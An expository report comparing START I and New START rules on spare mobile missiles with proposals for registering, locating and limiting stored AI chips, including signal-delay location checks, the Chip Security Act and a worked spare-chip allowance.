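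The SS-23 case is an imperfect test for START I because those missiles belonged to allied armies, and Moscow was much less likely to give ICBMs to its allies. A hidden stock of SS-25s would more likely have stayed on Soviet territory, where the location rules applied and a single sighting could have exposed a breach. Still, the case shows that declarations, inspections and factory monitoring can all miss weapons that a country moved before the counting began.

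### Disputes over mobile launchers

The START I disputes that the United States described publicly concerned launchers, inspections and flight-test data, not hidden ICBMs. The most serious dispute about mobile weapons involved new road-mobile launchers. Each party had to report a new launcher within five days of its first leaving the factory, but Russia moved some to an undeclared "break-in" area more than 60 miles away without reporting that they had left.

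In 2005 the U.S. State Department found that Russia "continues to violate" the rules on this point. Its report gives no Russian defence of the practice. The site's name suggests an ordinary reason, that crews drove new vehicles there to test them before delivery. But while the launchers were there, they were missing from the declared total, and the treaty did not permit spare launchers at such a site. *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) reports that the two sides later resolved a dispute over the movement of SS-27 launchers, which appears to be this one, citing Rose Gottemoeller, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification.

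The United States knew about the break-in area even though Russia had not declared it, so American intelligence could find at least some undeclared sites. But a launcher driving in the open is much easier to see than a canister in a warehouse.

Russia also kept some deployed SS-25 launchers outside the restricted areas where the treaty required it to base them, at two bases where those areas were still under construction. American inspectors could not carry out all their usual inspections there, and Russia could not fully provide the open displays for satellites, until the two governments agreed on an interim arrangement that made both possible. Russia later transferred the missiles and launchers elsewhere and eliminated the restricted areas. The United States closed the issue but found that basing the launchers outside restricted areas for so long had violated Article VI.

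Another dispute concerned the launch canisters on mobile launchers. Inspectors could not open full canisters but had a right to measure them to confirm the missile type. Russia refused to let them measure SS-24 canisters on rail launchers, and similar problems arose with the SS-25 and its successor, the SS-27.

The governments agreed on an arrangement for the two road-mobile types, but by 2005 they had not put it into effect for the SS-27. The United States found that Russia's refusal to allow measurement of the SS-24 violated the inspection rules. The issue mattered less in practice as Russia dismantled its rail-mobile force, and the last SS-24 launcher was gone by 2007.

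Measurement also caused trouble with Ukraine, which had inherited SS-24s. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) include a June 1997 statement urging Ukraine to let inspectors measure SS-24s that still had a coupling device attached. The parties had drafted but not finished a procedure for this, and the United States wanted Ukraine to follow the draft at its destruction sites in the meantime.

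The State Department attributed several of the disputes to differing interpretations of the inspection rules. It raised six new issues in the period covered by the 2005 report, roughly 2002 and 2003, and considered four of them closed. Some of the older disputes dated from the treaty's first year.

### Did Russia keep to the ceiling?

The former Soviet parties met START I's central limits early. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged*, an American official testified in October 1998 that they were already below the limit on deployed delivery vehicles, more than three years ahead of schedule. By December 2001 they had 1,136 deployed delivery vehicles and 5,518 deployed warheads, against limits of 1,600 and 6,000.

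In July 2010 the State Department reported that Russia had complied with the central limits throughout the treaty's 15-year term. That finding does not show whether Russia kept to the ceiling of 250 spare mobile missiles, because the central limits are in Article II and the ceiling is in Article IV. The 2005 report contains no allegation that Russia exceeded the ceiling. The Soviet Union had declared only 66 such missiles in the corrected data for 1990. Russia's last declaration, with data for July 2009, reportedly listed three spare SS-27s and 64 deployed ones, though these figures exclude the older SS-25.

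Some disputes were still open when the treaty expired. Gottemoeller called them minor technical matters, but outsiders could not judge because, according to The Moscow Times (2010), the two governments had agreed to keep them confidential. She also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START, which is hard to reconcile with the 2005 report, since it plainly accused Russia of violations. Her narrower statement, that there was no history of cheating on the treaty's central obligations, fits the published findings.

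Senator John McCain was less satisfied and called Russia's compliance record, including on the chemical and biological weapons treaties, "a matter of significant concern". Russia issued its own report in August 2010, with complaints about American conduct. According to Collina and Crail, the START complaints concerned five silos that the United States had converted for missile defence interceptors, and B-1 bombers that it had converted to non-nuclear missions.

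### New START without a ceiling on spares

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It does not cap spare missiles of any kind. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) states that the treaty "does not limit the number of nondeployed ICBMs". Its limit of 800 covers "deployed and non-deployed ICBM launchers", together with submarine launchers and heavy bombers. A missile in a depot is not a launcher, so a country could own any number of spare missiles without affecting its total.

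New START does restrict where nondeployed missiles may be. Article IV of its main text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, requires each party to locate "non-deployed ICBMs and non-deployed SLBMs only at" certain kinds of facility. The list resembles START I's and includes maintenance facilities, storage facilities, repair plants, factories and test ranges. Spare missiles may also move between facilities, but each transit may last "no more than 30 days". According to the Congressional Research Service, a party would violate the treaty if a spare missile were found at an unlisted facility or at a location other than the one recorded for it in the database.

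| Rule | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on spare mobile missiles | 250 | None |
| Closed list of places for spares | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on spares at a mobile base | 2 of each type | None in Article IV |
| Minimum distance between stores and launchers | Usually 100 km | None in Article IV |
| Time limit on each transit | 30 days | 30 days |
| Foreign monitors at missile factories | Yes | No |
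| Missiles with treaty serial numbers | ICBMs for mobile launchers | All ICBMs and SLBMs |

New START also changed when a missile counts as nondeployed. Under START I, a missile removed from its launcher for repair usually still counted as deployed while it stayed at the base. Under New START, removing a missile from its launcher for any reason makes both nondeployed, and the owner must report the change within five days. The database therefore tracks the actual position of each missile more closely, but the other side depends more on the owner's reports.

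New START improved on START I by using serial numbers more widely. The United States would receive the serial number and location of every Russian ICBM and SLBM, with a full update every six months, so it could keep a running count of declared spares even though no rule limited them. The public could not keep such a count, because Article VII lets each government publish the other's totals for deployed missiles and for launchers but gives no such general permission for spare missiles.

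Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check the database. Up to ten could be to bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, where the team could also check spares. The others could cover depots and repair plants. Under Article XI, the purposes of these other visits included confirming the declared numbers and types of "non-deployed strategic offensive arms" and checking that formerly declared facilities were not being used improperly.

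Advance notices replaced the permanent monitors at the factory. Russia had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the plant, and include its serial number. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, such notices help each side follow missile movements with satellites. They are most useful for missiles the owner intends to declare. A monitor at the gate could catch a missile that left without notice, but a satellite could do so only if it was observing the plant at the time and the load was recognisable in its images.

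### Why the governments gave up the ceiling

START I had many layers of limits because each side expected the other to look for ways around them. The Congressional Research Service explains that by 2010 the parties cared less about preventing every evasion and more about cooperation and openness. They also wanted freedom to choose their own mix of forces, so New START has no separate limits for mobile missiles.

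Once those limits were gone, the United States had less reason to keep monitors at Votkinsk. They had counted mobile missiles for START I and, before that, had distinguished ICBM stages from missiles that the INF Treaty banned. Russia had made clear years earlier that it would oppose continued monitoring because it had no similar post in the United States. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, neither the Bush nor the Obama administration insisted on it.

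New START's negotiators relied on a ceiling on launchers to prevent breakout. According to the government's analysis, the ceiling would limit the number of launchers available for rapid deployment. Like START I's ceiling on spare launchers, it restricts the extra missiles in a first salvo but does little to prevent reloading.

The committee also argued that Russia had little reason to cheat. Its forces were likely to shrink for economic reasons, and if it wanted more missiles it could build them openly. The United States could respond to a serious violation by putting more warheads on its own missiles and bombers, which had room for them. The point about open production is partly circular for spare missiles. Russia would not need to hide them because the treaty no longer capped their number, but a large declared stock could still supply a second salvo.

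Critics thought the United States had given up too much. Paula DeSutter, a former head of the State Department's verification bureau, judged New START "much less verifiable than the original START". In *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010), she warned that the United States would know significantly less about current and future Russian missiles. The Heritage Foundation counted the loss of the special checks on mobile ICBMs and the weaker rules for sharing flight-test data among the most significant changes.

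The committee said that under New START, as under START I, it would be difficult to establish with certainty how many nondeployed mobile ICBMs Russia had. It still considered the treaty effectively verifiable, provided that the government gave high priority to inspections and satellites.

### Ford's objections

Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, made the most detailed criticism of New START's treatment of spare missiles at New Paradigms Forum soon after the signing. He argued that each side could own as many spare ICBMs as it wished, with as many nuclear warheads on them as would fit. The treaty's text supports him on both points. Its limit of 1,550 warheads applies to "warheads on deployed ICBMs" and their submarine and bomber counterparts, and no article limits the number of spare missiles.

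Ford went further and suggested that a Russian mobile launcher could travel with one or more reload missiles that the treaty would not limit in any way. He overlooked Article IV, under which nondeployed missiles must stay at permitted places, except in transit between facilities. A reload missile following a launcher in the field would meet neither condition.

His objection is stronger in a less dramatic form. Russia could have kept dozens of missiles beside the garages of the launchers that might fire them, because maintenance facilities are on the permitted list and Article IV no longer limits each mobile base to two spares of each type. The main text also omits START I's minimum distance for depots, its limit on vehicles that can load missiles in the field and its ban on rapid reload, all of which were meant to slow a second salvo.

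Ford's other main objection concerned missiles on trains. START I's definition of a mobile launcher named both road and rail launchers. New START's definition covers only the launching mechanism and "the self-propelled device on which it is mounted". A railcar is not self-propelled, because a locomotive has to pull it. Ford concluded that the limits might not cover rail launchers at all, even with missiles on them.

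The Senate committee replied that the numerical limits do not depend on that definition, and its reading of them was better than Ford's. The limits apply to an "ICBM launcher", which the treaty's Protocol defines as "a device intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch an ICBM". A railcar that fits this definition is an ICBM launcher whether or not it can move itself. Ford complained that the treaty left the categories of deployed and nondeployed launcher undefined, but the Protocol defines both in paragraphs he himself cited.

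Ford had nevertheless found a gap in the rules for checking rail launchers. The committee conceded that provisions using the term "mobile launcher" would not cover them. Article III, for example, sets when a mobile launcher, a silo and a submarine launcher each begin to count, but not when a railcar that fits none of these descriptions would. The 30-day limit on moving empty launchers has the same gap, because it applies only to mobile launchers as the treaty defines them. Spare missiles for trains would still have been subject to the location rules, which cover every ICBM.

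The administration explained that neither side had rail-mobile missiles in service. If one side built them again, the treaty's consultative commission would work out how to inspect and report them. The committee considered a return to rail-mobile missiles unlikely, since Russia had just spent years dismantling its rail force with American help. It still recommended that the Senate attach a formal understanding on how the treaty would apply to rail launchers.

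### Suspension and expiry

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* describes a later State Department report that found Russia in violation for refusing inspections and failing to provide regular data updates. Russia said it would continue to observe the treaty's central numerical limits. That promise did not restrict spare missiles, because New START had never limited their number. The United States lost its information about how many spare missiles Russia had and where it kept them.

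Article XIV of New START set a term of ten years and allowed an extension "for a period of no more than five years". The parties used the full extension in 2021, so the treaty expired in February 2026. Its location rules, inspections, serial-number lists and notices were then no longer legally required, and no known successor treaty has restored them. The last cap on nondeployed mobile missiles had already ended when START I expired in December 2009.

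The United States still has the lists that Russia supplied before the suspension, but they become less useful as Russia builds, tests and retires missiles. For example, if Russian factories have produced 20 mobile missiles a year since February 2023, they had built more than 70 by October 2026 that are not on any U.S. list. The United States can still watch the factories and bases by satellite, but Russia no longer has to announce when a missile will leave the plant or report where it went.

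## Proposals and tools for controlling where AI chips are kept

The lists of permitted places for spare missiles lapsed with the treaties that contained them, but researchers and legislators now propose similar rules for AI chips. An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel. Companies use thousands of them together to train an AI model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it performs well. They use more chips to run the finished model for customers. AI computing capacity is usually measured in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that can perform about 989 trillion operations per second.

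People who want to limit AI training focus on chips for much the same reason that negotiators in the 1970s focused on silos. A finished model is a computer file that anyone with access can copy in secret, but the chips that trained it are expensive physical objects from a few suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors in them, and that only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

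A large data centre resembles a missile silo because it is fixed and visible from above. A chip in a box is more like a spare missile. It does nothing until someone installs it, but its owner can easily move it and store it under any roof.

### A draft agreement with a threshold of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. They drafted the full text of an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building it, though they acknowledge the political will does not yet exist. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted.

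The location rules apply to any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many. The draft's figures assume that each chip sustains about 989 trillion useful operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶:

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or two years

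Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the ban. That margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the equivalent of the 16-chip threshold would be about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. This is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as hardware.

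Article V of the draft requires each country to bring every set above the threshold into facilities that it has declared to the agreement's technical body. Large data centres may stay where they are, under private ownership, if inspectors can monitor them. The main duties are as follows:

- Within 120 days of entry into force, each country locates these chips, moves them to declared facilities and submits a register of their type, number and location, with serial numbers where available.
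- It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- It gives at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body must approve the move. Inspectors may watch.
- It does not spread its chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible.

The draft's transfer rule is stricter than START I's, which required notice of a spare missile's journey only after it had arrived. Its rule on the number of sites is looser, because START I allowed 50 storage and repair facilities, while the draft gives no number and lets the technical body order a country to merge sites. The United States and China can each veto that body's decisions, so either could block an order to merge its own sites.

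The 120-day deadline also looks optimistic compared with the timetable in the draft's appendix. Under that timetable, authorities start monitoring sets of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100, but take until the second year to find the rest.

Scher and colleagues cite a July 2025 report on verification from the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, for the general approach of locating existing chips, tracking new ones and checking how owners use them. They think inspectors need physical access to chips until built-in controls are more secure, and they cite a 2024 RAND study by Kulp and colleagues in support of such access.

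### What the draft says about chips not in use

The draft has no separate category for unused chips. Its threshold depends on how much the chips could compute, so 17 H100s boxed in one warehouse would have to be at a declared facility, just as 17 running ones would. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. This rule about discarded chips resembles START I's presumption that a launch canister contains a missile, and it prevents an owner from removing chips from the register by calling them scrap.

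New chips are monitored from the factory until their owners install them in declared facilities. The draft sets no deadline for installing them and no limit on how many may be stored before installation. Its Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, may limit annual production, partly to prevent a country from building up a stock for breakout, meaning a quick move after leaving the agreement. But a production limit restrains the stock only indirectly. A country that received 100,000 chips a year and installed 60,000 would have 120,000 in storage after three years without violating the draft, if it had declared them all.

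Undeclared chips would be harder to find in storage than in use. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, in large part because of the electricity they use and the heat they give off. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts when running, before cooling, but they draw no power in storage. Finding stored chips would depend mostly on sales records, informants and searches. Scher and colleagues expect sets of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find even when they are running.

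Each country would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year at suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. START I gave no such right to visit an undeclared warehouse. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto visits to warehouses on their own territory. The right might therefore be of little use between these two countries, which most need reassurance about each other.

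Scher and colleagues cite START I repeatedly, for instance as precedent for exchanging site coordinates and sharing flight-test data. They do not mention its limit of 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers or its list of places where spares could be kept. They say the treaty kept ICBMs away from space launch facilities, but Article IV allowed spare ICBMs there. The omission matters because their clauses on surplus and newly made chips, like the spare-missile rules, deal with equipment that is idle now but usable later.

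### Locating a chip by signal delay

If a chip is running and connected to a network, a verifier can estimate where it is without sending anyone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the method. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over an encrypted connection. The chip answers, using a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

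maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in optical fibre. A round trip of 5 milliseconds allows 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most about 750 kilometres away, or about 500 if the signal travels entirely through fibre.

| Round-trip time | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through fibre |
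|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, since radio and satellite links carry signals faster than fibre does. The result can still be good enough for export enforcement. If a landmark in Singapore gets a genuine answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in China. An answer from China's island province of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds.

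The test can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has left. Even a chip in the next building may take 20 milliseconds to reply if the network is busy or the signal takes an indirect route.

Using several landmarks narrows the area. If two landmarks 800 kilometres apart each place a chip within 500 kilometres, it must lie where the two circles overlap, a region 200 kilometres wide and 600 long, which may be small enough to identify the country but not the warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier catalogue that Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, rates the method as relatively low in precision. A landmark very close to the chip can locate it much more precisely, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The same paper suggests that a secure device attached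 to the chip could take the measurement and report only that the chip is in a permitted area, which might suit an owner who does not want to reveal the site.

The method is cheap. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a determined owner can defeat these checks and recommend combining them with inspections and other records.

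### Chips that cannot answer

A chip without power or a network connection cannot respond to a landmark. A missing response does not show whether the chip is in a box, switched off, broken or held by a smuggler. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the method provides little information while chips are being shipped or stored and would not detect a diversion on the way to a data centre.

This gap is serious because smuggling often happens before installation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald on the usual route, in which a shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a third country such as Malaysia, and someone then relabels them and ships them to China. A chip on that route may never respond to a landmark in the country that was supposed to receive it.

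Unused chips therefore need older methods, starting with a register that links each serial number to an owner and a place. Avellar and Grunewald propose one for exported chips, with random return requests to test it. The authorities would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. If an owner should have 10,000 chips but 500 are missing, a random request for 60 of them has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that the owner cannot send:

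1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Returning chips from a data centre disrupts work slightly, although data centres already replace failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. Returning a chip from storage is even less disruptive because nobody has to remove it from a server. But random requests to return chips test only the registered stock, so they cannot reveal a warehouse full of unregistered chips.

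Seals and cameras can reduce the number of inspection visits. Once inspectors have counted the chips in a container and sealed it, an intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened it since. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

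Someone still has to inspect the contents, and labels alone are poor evidence. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had shown inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers after sending the real ones to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that equipment works, and consider a cryptographic response from a powered-on chip stronger evidence than a printed serial number. In a warehouse, inspectors could unpack a random sample of chips, connect them to a test server and check the responses.

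### American export controls and the Chip Security Act

The location measures closest to adoption are American and one-sided. Export controls only restrict where American chips may go. A mutual limit would also have to restrict how many chips the United States keeps, give China the right to inspect American data centres and cover the chips that Chinese companies make for themselves. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement would let governments test tools for a later agreement. Such an agreement could probably use the same timing methods, but it would need different arrangements for running them, because China would have little reason to trust measurements from servers under American control.

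The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before their export. An August 2025 version gave it a year (US House of Representatives, 2025).

For unused chips, the choice of methods matters more than the deadline, because an auditor can count chips in boxes that a signal cannot reach. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have accepted signal-delay checks, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, or regular certification by an American company that it still controlled the chips.

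The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the package. Eastland describes the act's requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that the final text still allows methods suited to stored chips.

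The act would not require chips to stop working if they were moved. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause under which the law does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, by contrast, lists remote deactivation among the tools the technical body may adopt.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced in December 2026 that it would require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. The requirement applies to "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Avellar and Grunewald had earlier described Nvidia's plans to estimate a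 chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, so the company's checks would presumably also be unable to locate boxed chips.

A chip's location also doesn't reliably show who benefits from it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia while every chip stays where its export licence requires. In November 2026, the Commerce Department took a first step toward blocking Chinese access to large clusters abroad. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions with a similar aim.

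Enforcing any of these rules requires staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully solve the problem, and they want accredited private auditors to do some of the checks. Congress may also enlist informants, such as employees who have seen a hidden warehouse and could report chips that no landmark can detect. The Senate has passed a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected after their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

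### How many chips are smuggled or idle

Published investigations and later prosecutions make it hard to believe the 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. The number of diverted chips is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they give no method for the estimate. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, those chips would be worth $3 billion to $31 billion.

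Even the lower figure would matter for the proposed agreement. If someone installed 100,000 H100s in one data centre, the chips could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

A Financial Times investigation, described by Transformer, gives a narrower but better-supported figure. It found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months of 2025. At $31,000 each, that would be about 32,000 H100s, or fewer if the buyers paid black-market prices. A full year at the same rate would bring the total to about 128,000, near the bottom of Scher and colleagues' range, but three months of data is weak support for an annual estimate.

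Court cases and official statements show that large smuggling schemes exist, but not how much smuggling occurs in total. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that they were accused of conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. The office of Mike Rounds, the senator who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. These figures may overlap, so adding them could count the same chips twice.

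Smuggled chips may be in use. Grunewald told Transformer that some shipments contain only a handful of chips, while others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Smuggling estimates are therefore a poor guide to how many chips are in storage.

Lawful owners may also have chips waiting for electricity or space in a data centre, and American export records could not show how many. According to Avellar and Grunewald, licence applications and export filings record the quantities shipped and the intended users, but not what is at a site today. General record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres in a special programme for approved foreign buyers must keep such logs and report to the government every six months. If an ordinary buyer received 20,000 chips last year, the Commerce Department could know about the delivery without knowing how many were running and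 how many were still in boxes.

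## Designing a storage rule for unused AI chips

A government that wanted to limit unused AI chips would have to decide, as START I's drafters did, what to count, how many spares to allow, where owners may keep them, how to check, and what to do about a discrepancy. Published proposals answer only some of these questions. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement includes a unit of computing capacity, a register, advance notice of transfers and a rule for broken chips, but it has no spare allowance and no counterpart to the 100-kilometre rule. The allowances, deadlines and thresholds given below to fill those gaps are illustrations based on START I and chip industry data, and no government or institute has proposed them.

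### What to count

An AI chip takes several forms on its way to a data centre. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a factory fabricates the processor and a packaging plant then encloses it. Assemblers mount the packaged chip on a circuit board to make a device, and server makers put the devices into machines that fit in a rack.

The package, which holds the processor and its memory, is a better unit to count than the server or the board. Counting servers would miss chips on loose boards, and counting boards would miss packages that nobody had mounted yet. START I counted some missiles by their first stages because the missiles could not work without them, and servers and boards likewise cannot work without packages. An empty board would not count, just as those missiles' upper stages did not.

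A count of chips does not measure their computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *AI chips* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. The combined computing capacity of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were more powerful. A ceiling on the number of chips would have missed part of that growth.

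A chip rule could count packages by serial number and attribute a fixed number of H100-equivalents to each type of chip, just as START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. The average for that TPU shipment would be 2.5.

The parties would have to negotiate these values, because they depend on how chip performance is measured. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic and calls the result an imperfect proxy for real performance. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit arithmetic and add a memory test to stop people from spreading a banned training run over many small sets of chips. Under that test, any set with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory must be in a declared facility, even if its processors are slow.

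### When a chip starts to count

Missiles counted under START I once they left the factory. The nearest equivalent for an AI chip is when it leaves the packaging plant, because AI processors are hard to separate from other chips before then. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor output in 2025, so monitors at a wafer factory would spend most of their time on chips for phones and other products. The same four companies used over 90 percent of the capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that joins a processor to fast memory.

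The 90 percent figure describes the buyers of packaging. The plants that do the packaging are also concentrated, but less so each year. TSMC expects to keep most CoWoS work, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. The article also relays a report that Google will use EMIB, a rival Intel process, for its next TPU. A DIGITIMES forecast for 2026 classed 28 percent of world capacity as "CoWoS-like" and named Amkor and SJ Semiconductor among the companies adding capacity.

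TSMC is expanding quickly. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI suggest that its lines could process 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and IDC (2026) reports that TSMC has since raised its target to 125,000. Monitors at TSMC's gates would see most new AI chips today, but more plants would need monitors as the industry spreads.

Scher and colleagues would begin earlier, at the factories that make processors and memory. A compromise could follow START I's rule for rocket motors, which confined the motors to listed plants but didn't limit how many there were. A chip rule could likewise confine unpackaged AI processors and memory stacks to listed plants, and start counting chips only when they are packaged.

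Epoch AI estimates that packaging takes place about eight weeks before a chip ships, so a rule that counts chips from packaging would always count roughly two months of production as unused. At 800,000 chips a quarter, that is nearly 500,000 TPUs from one supplier. The rule would need a separate category for chips still in manufacture, or they would far exceed any allowance for spares.

### How many spares to allow

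An allowance for chips can start from need, since a data centre has to replace failed chips until the next delivery arrives:

spares = installed chips × share failing per year × months of resupply ÷ 12

Take an owner with 100,000 installed chips, 9 percent of which fail each year, and a supplier that needs three months to deliver more:

100,000 × 0.09 × 3 ÷ 12 = 2,250 spares

The 9 percent comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the reliability of large computers, records that faulty processors interrupted the training 148 times in 54 days and faulty memory 72 times. At that rate, the interruptions in a year would equal about 9 percent of the number of chips. Some of the chips may have worked again after a restart, so Meta probably replaced fewer.

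Other sources give widely different rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites an IBM figure of 2 to 5 percent a month but does not specify whether it refers to chips or whole servers. The study of 1,056 chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. Goedecke, a blogger who looked for evidence on chip lifetimes, repeats an anonymous claim that a university cluster had a failure rate below 20 percent over six years, an average of less than about 3.3 percent a year.

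The table applies each rate to 100,000 chips and three months' resupply.

| Basis | Failure rate | Spares needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements among 1,056 chips | 0.45% a year | 113 |
| University cluster | At most 3.3% a year | Up to 830 |
| Meta's interruptions | 9% a year | 2,250 |
| IBM's hardware failures, if they refer to chips | 2–5% a month | 6,000–15,000 |

None of these figures is reliable enough for a treaty. The lowest is based on real replacements but covers few chips, and the highest may not describe chips at all. Nine percent is a defensible starting figure because it comes from a large cluster and probably errs on the high side. But if only 0.45 percent of chips fail, 2,250 spares would last five years, and the owner could use nearly all of them for something else. The parties could require owners to report each failed chip before they draw a replacement. After a year, they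 would have a measured rate and could lower the allowance.

Small owners need proportionally more spares. If failures are independent, the owner of 100,000 chips would have enough in 99 quarters out of 100 with about 2,360 spares, only 5 percent above the average need. An owner of 1,000 chips should expect 22 or 23 failures a quarter but would need about 34 spares to be equally sure of having enough. A hundred such owners would need 3,400 spares if each kept its own, but about 2,360 if they shared a depot. These figures would not hold if a design defect made many chips fail together.

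The rule also needs to account for failed chips. At a 9 percent annual failure rate, the owner of 100,000 chips removes 9,000 a year, and under Scher and colleagues' draft each still counts as working until an authority certifies its destruction. If that takes six months, 4,500 failed chips will be awaiting certification at any time, twice the spare allowance. START I counted missiles awaiting destruction toward its limit of 250, but it dealt with far fewer items. Storing failed chips in sealed containers and counting them separately would keep destruction delays from using up an honest owner's spare allowance.

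Even a modest allowance needs monitoring, because 2,250 H100s running at full speed would reach the draft's banned total of 10²⁴ operations in just over five days. These spares would add little to what the owner's 100,000 installed chips could do in a declared data centre, but someone could move the spares to an undeclared one.

### New chips waiting for a rack

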